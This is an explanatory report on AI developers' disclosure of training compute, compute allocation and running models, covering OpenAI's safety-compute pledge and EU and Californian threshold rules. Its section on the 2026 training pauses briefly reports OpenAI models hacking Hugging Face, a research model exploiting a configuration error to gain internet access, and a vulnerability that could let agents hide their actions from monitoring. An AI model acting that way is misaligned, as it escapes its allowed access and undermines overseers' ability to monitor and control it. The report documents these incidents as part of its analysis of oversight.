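# How much detail AI developers should disclose about training compute and running models

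## What outsiders can learn today about compute and running models

The companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and publish little about it. Compute disclosure means reporting how much compute went into a model, how the company divides its chips among research, training and serving customers, and which models it is running. This information could help outsiders assess claims they cannot observe, such as a company's claim that it has stopped training a model. Developers and outside researchers disagree about how detailed these figures should be.

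A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, describes how a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict a huge unstructured body of data (pretraining), and then applies techniques such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out particular abilities. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces output for customers or for the developer's own staff and software agents. The model also produces a lot of output during reinforcement learning, so whoever drafts a disclosure has to decide whether to count that as training or inference.

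Both kinds of work run on specialised chips: Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Huawei's Ascend. The basic unit for what the chips do is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training takes so many of them that people write the totals as powers of ten. The Israeli company AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, and readers of disclosures mix the two up all the time.)

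A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or used for one hour. The term is ambiguous because a chip that sits idle while engineers fix a crash is still reserved but isn't being used. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that the run achieved. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed 40% of that peak, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a run the size of AI21's would take some 420,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand H100s for two and a half weeks.

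Developers also own and rent mixtures of chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to log and publish their compute, and their sample log lists Nvidia's GB200 and H100 alongside Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2. These chips do different amounts of computation in an hour. The H100-equivalent puts them on a common scale by converting each chip into the number of H100s with the same computing power. In 2024, for example, Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100s for one of its models. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so 16,000 of them are a little over 5,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on which number format is used to measure peak speed, and it ignores memory, so two careful people can get different answers.

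A developer can use these units to measure a training run, its compute allocation, or its fleet. A training run is a single project with a beginning and an end. Compute allocation is how the whole company divides its compute among research, training, safety work, and serving customers over some period. The fleet is all the copies of the developer's models running at a given time, inside and outside the company.

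Someone who knows one of these can't work out the others from it. Suppose a company finishes its largest training run in June and uses the same chips to serve customers in July. The FLOP figure for the run stays the same, but the split of compute between training and inference changes completely. If the company then reassigns half the copies of the model serving customers to its own engineers, inference keeps the same share of compute, but half of those copies now do internal work.

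### What "detailed" means

People who argue about how detailed a disclosure should be often run together four separate choices, which together make up its granularity.

Outsiders can learn more from a breakdown of costs by category than from a total. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost an estimated $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. Someone who mistook the total for the cost of the final pretraining run would overestimate that cost by a factor of five.

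Long reporting periods can also hide interruptions. If a developer halts a run for two weeks and then gives it twice the chips for the next two, the four-week total is the same as if the run had never stopped, whereas weekly figures would show the halt.

The precision of figures can vary within a single disclosure. AI21 reported its training compute to three significant figures, but in the same year it put its carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes, a 150-fold range.

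The last is the delay before release. OpenAI's November post includes a measure of training progress, described below, for models going back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022, so the oldest data point was about four years old when OpenAI first published it.

A disclosure can be detailed in one of these respects and coarse in the others. For example, a company could report how it divided its compute to the nearest tenth of a percent, but only for a whole calendar year, and publish the figures eighteen months later. That would suit a historian of the industry but be useless to someone who wants to know whether the company is keeping a promise this month.

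Who receives a figure is a separate choice from how detailed it is. In April 2026, Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* relayed a Bloomberg report on an OpenAI memo to some of its investors, in which the company put its computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, triple the year before. OpenAI addressed even this coarse annual figure to investors and not to the public. A developer could also give an outside assessor a weekly breakdown and everyone else an annual total, and a law can require developers to report a figure to a regulator without making it public.

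### What developers publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's parameter count, 175 billion, and its training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute". OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It also said it planned to give more technical detail to third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the models, describes the later documentation as a fragmented mixture of system cards (safety documents that accompany a release), launch posts and model pages.

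The best industry-wide record is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Wan and colleagues wrote 100 indicators for the 2025 edition, each of which a company either satisfies or doesn't. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 what happens after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports, and the team gathered public documents for the other six, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then offer corrections or dispute their scores, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

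The average score came to 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024.

Nine of the indicators deal with compute. They cover the compute used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the duration of the run, the type and number of chips, the compute provider, the energy use, carbon emissions and water use, and how the developer allocates compute among its teams. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, satisfied all nine. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came third with four, for disclosing the duration, the hardware, the provider and the internal allocation. AI21 and Meta satisfied two each, Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI one each, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney none. The compute provider was the only one of the nine items that more than half of the companies disclosed.

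The two perfect scores are less encouraging than they look because they went to developers with small training runs. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. By outside estimates, the models that used the most compute came from the developers that Wan and colleagues found most opaque, so the public record is close to empty for the models that people argue about.

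The fall in the average score from 58 does not mean much on its own. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reused the 100 indicators of 2023, when the average was 37, so those two editions are reasonably comparable. In 2025 the team replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged, and the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the revision made several of them harder to meet. The companies changed too. Fourteen wrote their own reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, and reports that companies write themselves score about twice as high as those the team compiles. Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both years helps somewhat, and seven of them scored lower, but the indicators still differ between the two years.

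Cases where a company stopped disclosing something specific are better evidence, because the question stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing its figures for training compute, energy and carbon. Wan and colleagues also count Meta as a partial case, because it switched from reporting a number of chips (the 16,000 A100s) to reporting chip-hours (7.38 million on H100s for its Llama 4 models). That case is debatable, because chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute. At the same assumed 40% of peak, 7.38 million chip-hours is about 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas a chip count gives no estimate unless you also know how long the chips ran.

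Companies also disclose little about what happens after release. They averaged 25% on the indicators for usage data, which cover such things as how much people use a model and in which countries. No company gave detailed statistics on how much its flagship model is used. Two companies, Writer and IBM, still scored 100% and 80% on these indicators, probably because a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it. Both firms say that they don't see much of what their business customers do with the models. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that a company disclosed usage data. None of the 100 indicators covers how many copies of a model are running.

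*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no public sign of which chips were used in training for more than 40% of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, even though their developers had released the parameters. The study used software to search each model's description page, research paper and code repository, and had a language model judge the weaker evidence. The software may have missed some disclosures. A few Chinese developers, for example, disclose their hardware only in announcements in Chinese. But the study also set a low bar for identifying hardware. A mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, was enough to classify a model as trained on Nvidia chips, though it doesn't show how many chips were used or for how many hours.

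Ríos and colleagues found the hardware used for inference just as obscure. It may differ from the training hardware, and it can affect what the model does. They cite tests by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, in which the model GLM-4.6 scored from roughly 0% to 85% on the same set of hard science questions, depending on which company served it. Hardware is only one part of a company's serving setup, but a fleet report that gave only a model's name would still leave out a lot that can affect how the model performs.

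When developers don't publish their compute figures, outsiders can estimate them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from September 2026, covers the computing capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates measure the compute each developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Outsiders can also look at spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by You for Epoch AI. These figures are totals, so they can't show how much compute went to training new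 models and how much to answering customers. Spending figures also change with the price of chips.

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest developers voluntarily disclosed internal data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The values fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but judged the disclosure worthwhile.

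Outsiders began analyzing OpenAI's published losses within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the series with a break in February 2026. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. It published no compute figures with the losses, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the steeper fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

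## Which claims the figures have to support

Training compute totals would have helped outsiders interpret OpenAI's losses, but they would not have shown whether the company really stopped training for eleven days in September 2026, because a run uses the same total compute with or without a break. Anyone drafting a disclosure therefore has to decide which claim it should support before choosing the figures.

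Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who work on corporate reporting, similarly argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should start from who will read a report and what that reader has to decide. They borrow the idea of materiality from accounting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably change the reader's decision. This helps a company choose topics, but a figure on a material topic can still be useless. For example, an investor may care a lot about whether a company paused a training run, but an annual compute total won't show whether it did.

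### Five kinds of claim

Developers make claims about how capable their strongest model is, and they have reasons to exaggerate its capability to investors and understate it to regulators. Training compute is only a rough check on these claims, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. The figure can also mislead if a developer reports compute only for the models it has released, since the report looks the same whether or not it has a stronger model in-house.

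Claims about how fast capabilities are growing need a series of measurements, like OpenAI's log-perplexity values, and the method has to stay the same throughout. A developer that starts counting reinforcement learning as training halfway through the series will report a jump in compute without any change in its models. Progress will also look slower than it was if a company holds a finished model back for six months and dates it by its release.

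A developer may also claim that it paused, slowed or postponed a training run. It may claim that it devotes a stated share of its compute to safety, which requires someone to define both "safety" and the total.

The remaining kind of claim is about limits on internal use. A company might promise that only its security testers will use a new model before release, or that no more than 2,000 copies will run inside the company at once. A monthly average below 2,000 wouldn't show that the company kept the second promise. If 10,000 copies ran for three days and none ran for the rest of a 30-day month, the average would be 1,000.

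### A test for each figure

A figure supports a claim only if it is likelier to appear when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(figure | claim true) ÷ P(figure | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the figure if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the figure is not evidence for or against the claim, however precise it is. A ratio below 1 means the figure is evidence against the claim. To update, a reader multiplies her prior odds on the claim by the ratio.

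Suppose a developer says it paused its largest run for two weeks, and an outsider gives even odds that this is true. The developer then publishes the run's weekly compute, which falls almost to zero for two weeks. If the pause was real, the chance of seeing that drop is perhaps 90% (sloppy bookkeeping might hide it). If it wasn't, the chance is perhaps 5%, since a long hardware failure would look much the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which takes the odds from 1:1 to 18:1, or a probability of about 95%. If the figures had shown no drop, the ratio would have been 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, and the probability would have fallen to about 10%.

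Now suppose the developer publishes only a quarterly total, and it is close to the previous quarter's. A company can easily make up two lost weeks out of thirteen, so an unremarkable total might have a 60% chance of appearing after a pause and a 70% chance without one. The ratio is 0.86, which lowers the outsider's probability that there was a pause only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

These probabilities are invented, and they assume that the developer reports honestly. If a developer that had not paused would fake the weekly drop 30% of the time, the chance of seeing a drop without a pause rises from 5% to 33.5%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to 2.7, and the outsider ends up 73% confident that the developer paused. Most of the value of the weekly figures therefore depends on whether someone can check them.

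The table applies the test to the five kinds of claim. Each row gives roughly the least a developer could report for the figures to differ depending on whether it kept its promise. No standard sets the reporting periods, so they are judgments about how quickly a company could break the promise and then make up the difference.

| Claim | Minimum figure | Breakdown | Reporting period |
|---|---|---|---|
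| How capable the strongest model is | Training compute and scores on a fixed set of tests | By model, including models that only staff use | At the end of each large run, and again after major further training |
| How fast capabilities are growing | The same capability measure for successive models, with training compute and the date training ended | By model, with pretraining separate from reinforcement learning | Quarterly, with at least two years of earlier values |
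| A run was paused, slowed or delayed | Compute used by the run; for a delay, also a planned start date filed in advance | By run, with the uses to which the company put the freed chips | At most half the length of the claimed pause |
| A stated share of compute goes to safety | H100-equivalent hours spent on safety, and the total they are a share of | By project, with work that also improves capabilities listed separately | Quarterly, against a schedule published at the start |
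| Internal use stays within limits | Highest number of copies running at once | By model and purpose, with any exempt uses listed separately | Daily peaks, reported monthly |

Each reporting period can be at most half as long as the pause the figures need to show, because the pause may start partway through a period. A two-week pause from the 8th to the 21st would leave some activity in both half-monthly figures, whereas any two-week pause covers at least one whole week in weekly figures. Claims about capability need test scores as well as compute figures, and even both together can't rule out that the developer tested its model badly.

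### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says the company is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

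These sources were anonymous, and a disbanded team has grievances. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that percentage counts chips, the team's share of computing power could be even lower, because older chips are slower. For example, two A100s in a fleet with 98 H100s are 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power.

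It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100-equivalents by July 2023 (a made-up figure). Setting aside 20% of them for four years would come to 80,000 chip-years, and setting aside 5% would come to 20,000. If the promise was 20% of whatever OpenAI had in each year, and its capacity tripled annually, as it reportedly did in 2025, the total would be 800,000. The most generous reading of the promise therefore gives forty times as much compute as the least generous.

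"Secured to date" therefore matters more than the 20%. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would have 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the fourth year, so it could deliver all 80,000 chip-years in that year alone with 3% of its compute. For the 5% version it would need less than 1%. If saving nearly everything for the last year, which ends in July 2027, counts as keeping the promise, then outsiders would expect a share of 1% in 2024 whether the company meant to keep the promise or had forgotten about it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

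OpenAI's later statements made the promise vaguer. In July 2024, five US senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Schatz's office, whether the company still planned to honor the commitment. They asked it to describe the steps it was taking if so, and to state the percentage of its computing resources going to safety research if not. OpenAI could therefore answer yes without giving the percentage. It replied that it would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

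Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduces the post. The post omits "secured to date" and presents the commitment as the one from the previous July. OpenAI has a point that the promise was never for the Superalignment team alone, because the 2023 announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement also described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, including what the company would have done anyway, OpenAI could reach 20% without giving any more computing resources to superintelligence alignment.

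To make the pledge checkable, OpenAI would have had to publish its July 2023 compute stock in H100-equivalents, a yearly schedule for using the 20%, and the compute used each quarter on superintelligence alignment, separately from other safety work. OpenAI already set budgets quarterly, so this would have required little new bookkeeping. The figures could also have settled a disagreement among Kahn's sources. Five said the team's compute problems worsened after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, but one said the problems had been there from the beginning.

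A report on a team's share of compute should also include the requests for compute that the company refused. A team of about 25 people might have a low share because it has no large experiments ready or because the company is withholding chips, and readers can't tell which from the share alone.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face. It announced on August 18 that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Outsiders would need different figures to confirm each measure. The two-week stop would appear as a drop in weekly compute only if OpenAI reported deployment-focused training separately, because other training projects could use the freed chips. The planned run would show zero compute whether or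 not it was being held back, so outsiders could confirm the hold only if OpenAI had given someone the planned start date beforehand.

The September pause is easier to check because its dates were reported. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, by its count 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which would mean that OpenAI kept training for another 18 days, though the date may be a slip for September 20. Daily compute figures for the affected runs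 would show when they stopped.

If these runs normally used the same compute every day, stopping from September 20 to 30 would cut their September total by 37%, their quarterly total by 12% and their annual total by 3%. In practice, compute use varies a lot as runs finish and new ones begin, so a 12% fall in a quarter could easily happen without a pause. The pause would stand out in weekly figures because it covers the whole week from Monday, September 21 to Sunday, September 27.

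The figures would also have to report exempt uses separately from the models and activities that the pause covered. If pretraining carried on while reinforcement learning stopped, total training compute might barely have dipped. During the pause, OpenAI also tested its defenses with teams of AI agents that tried to break out of their restricted environments. If those agents ran on its most capable models, internal inference never fell to zero, and an outsider who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the company had cheated.

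OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, so anyone relying on its announcements could have thought for three weeks that the pause was still on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This is a serious problem for claims about internal use, because the company might report its logs honestly and still undercount, since the agents it is counting can affect the logs.

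Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had put off pretraining a new frontier base model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the model's parameters. The disclosure was in the document it filed to sell shares to the public, where false statements carry legal liability. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* says the interruption lasted more than a month and uses both "paused" and "delayed" for it. Checking a pause requires different evidence from checking a delay. If Anthropic had begun the run and then stopped, weekly compute figures for the run would show a gap. If it had not begun the run, outsiders would need a plan filed in advance and a record of what the chips set aside for the run did in the meantime.

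Spending figures can't replace either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes press coverage of the filing that compares Anthropic's spending on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 with the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. A one-month delay would be hard to detect in totals that cover six months or a year. It might not change spending at all, because Anthropic has committed $252 billion to computing contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that it must pay "regardless of actual usage".

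Even perfect compute figures would not confirm Anthropic's reason for the delay. A run delayed five weeks by security work would look the same as one delayed five weeks because the training data wasn't ready. To tell them apart, an outside assessor would need dated records of the decision and of the security work. Anthropic also says in the filing that it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Total training compute could stay the same if the model practiced in other environments instead, so only a breakdown of compute by type of environment would help check this claim.

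### When a rule asks for the wrong figure

Governments that require disclosure can make the same mistake as a company that picks a convenient total. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in rules about training data, each of which overlooks a gap. The specification gap is between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. The enforcement gap is between requiring disclosures and ensuring that companies make them accurately. The impact gap is between publishing information and changing what companies do.

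Shen and colleagues' clearest case of a specification gap concerns personal data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training datasets include personal information. That describes the dataset in general, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own data needs to be able to submit a query and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. For each objective, they set out the minimum disclosure needed and how someone could verify it, and the table above does the same.

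A compute rule can have the same gap. A legislature might want to know whether developers keep their promises to pause, and require them to report their total training compute each year. Every company could comply in full, and the legislature still wouldn't know whether they had kept their promises, however precise the figures were.

On enforcement, Shen and colleagues draw on American food labels, which are often cited as a model for AI transparency. In 1994, random sampling by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The comparison only partly applies to compute. There are hundreds of thousands of food claims to check but only a handful of companies with very large training runs, and chip-hours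 are easier to count than the copyrighted passages in a dataset. However, "safety research" is at least as hard to define as anything on a food label.

The impact gap should also be narrower for compute, at least where the reader is a regulator or investor who can act on a number. Shen and colleagues worry mostly about consumers, who get more information than they can absorb and may have no better product to switch to. But one of their examples also applies to the share of compute a developer spends on safety. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for omitting it. A developer that has promised 20% has a similar incentive to relabel existing projects as safety work, which would raise its reported share without changing the research.

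## Reporting a training run

Relabelling work can change a training total as easily as it can change a safety share. The operations that adjust a model's parameters clearly count as training. But a developer also spends compute on generating practice material for the model, on versions it discards, and on older models used to train the new one, and someone has to decide how much of that compute to count as part of the run.

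### Two ways to compute the total

The arithmetic method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it processes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and the training software then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those active parameters go into the formula. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

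6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

"Tokens" here means tokens processed, which can be far more than the dataset contains. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion in all. Using the dataset's size in the formula would give an answer 164 times too small. The formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of text the model processes at once, so it underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents.

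The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. If the developer used 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, then:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation is the least reliable of these inputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that it usually falls between 20% and 60%. For the same chips and 90 days, that range gives estimates from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can also get the peak speed wrong. Chips like the H100 run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a developer that uses the wrong line of the data sheet will be off by a factor of two.

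Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for this run is 6.1 × 10²⁵. A big gap between the two figures would suggest a mistake or an omission. The 23 pairs came from Epoch AI, which works from outside the companies, so a developer with its own logs should be able to get the two figures to within a factor of less than 1.4.

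Comparing the two figures is only useful if they are independent, and often they aren't. Engineers commonly measure utilisation by taking the tokens the run processes per second, multiplying by the operations each token should need, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. That calculation already uses the arithmetic formula, so a developer who feeds the result into the hardware method will get the arithmetic answer back, whatever the chips did. Developers should therefore report how they measured utilisation. Readings from the chips' own counters are much better evidence than this calculation.

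Counters also include operations that the training software repeats. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them. If it recalculates all of them, it repeats the prediction step, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the original six. A counter would then record 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a run that the arithmetic puts at 6 × 10²⁵. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know about the recalculation won't be able to account for a quarter of the recorded operations.

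### What counts as training

So far the total covers only pretraining. Suppose the developer also used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP beforehand to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another of its models, and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP afterward for reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 75% more than pretraining alone.

The difference matters because legal duties depend on compute thresholds. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The run in this example is well over the EU threshold however the developer counts, but it is over the state threshold only if the developer counts both the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning.

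California's SB 53 covers foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Including the reinforcement learning brings this run to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the law applies to this model only if generating that data was part of the "original training run", which a developer's lawyers would presumably dispute.

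The European Commission's general rule is more specific: developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for generating synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible, and compute for samples the developer rejected. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. In the worked example, a developer that kept a tenth of its samples and counted only those would report 1.5 × 10²⁴ instead of 1.5 × 10²⁵, and its total would drop back to 9.15 × 10²⁵.

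The Commission does not count compute that helps the model only through what people learned from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. It also leaves out reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the training of any teacher model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (a technique called distillation).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sets out its own rules in *Measuring Training Compute*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Measuring Training Compute* does not count recomputation or any version of a model that the developer discarded. If a developer makes several variants of one model that each pass a threshold, the Forum proposes that it report only the best of them about every six months.

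| Compute spent on | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Implied | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Discarded versions and experiments | Left out | Exploratory research and failed data experiments left out | Not mentioned |
| Training teacher models | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned |
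| Training reward models | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Recomputation | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Error allowed | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated |

The two error allowances aren't really comparable, because the Forum's 5% covers shortcuts in the calculation, such as ignoring minor parts of the model, while the Commission's 30% covers all errors, including uncertainty about utilisation. The Commission also requires developers to document their assumptions. A developer whose true total was 1.05 × 10²⁶ could report as little as 8.1 × 10²⁵ and stay within the 30% allowance. That error would do no harm in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵, but it would wrongly put the model below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

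Even where everyone agrees that reinforcement learning counts as training compute, developers can measure it differently. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes about 6 more. At 200 billion active parameters, generating some 19 trillion tokens and training on each of them once would use the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the example, a quarter of them for generation. A developer that treats generation as inference and reports only the updates would put reinforcement learning at 2.25 × 10²⁵ and the whole run at 9.75 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold. The Commission's treatment of rejected samples suggests that generation should count, and California's wording is most naturally read the same way, but neither text addresses the question directly.

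Which operations a compute total should include depends on the claim it supports. A total used to judge a model's capability should leave out recomputation, which doesn't make the model more capable. But checking whether 20,000 chips were busy in March requires counting every operation they performed, so a single total can't serve both purposes.

### Seven accounting principles

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers keep large parts of their work out of the count. They propose seven principles for a standard that is harder to game:

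1. Count everything the developer spends on the project. Otherwise it can shift work into activities that don't count, for example by training a powerful teacher first and then reporting only the cheap student.
2. Leave out open models and datasets that the developer got from others for free. A developer could abuse this by publishing its own half-finished base model and then treating it as a free resource, so anything it released itself in the previous six months or so should still count.
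3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data. If this work counted, a developer close to a threshold could get under it by doing less.
4. Allow reasonable estimates. A developer that buys answers from another company's closed model can't know how much compute went into them, but it can estimate the amount from the price, so it has no excuse for entering zero.
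5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check. A developer would have to justify each estimate and exemption, and couldn't hide a dubious one inside a total.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Text from a machine is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while text from people is expensive and takes none, so a developer could slip under a single threshold by swapping one for the other.
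7. Update the thresholds and the standards often, perhaps every quarter or every six months, so that developers can't rely on techniques that the rules don't yet cover.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did the opposite of the sixth principle. As Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill's final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. A developer could have avoided coverage by staying under either threshold.

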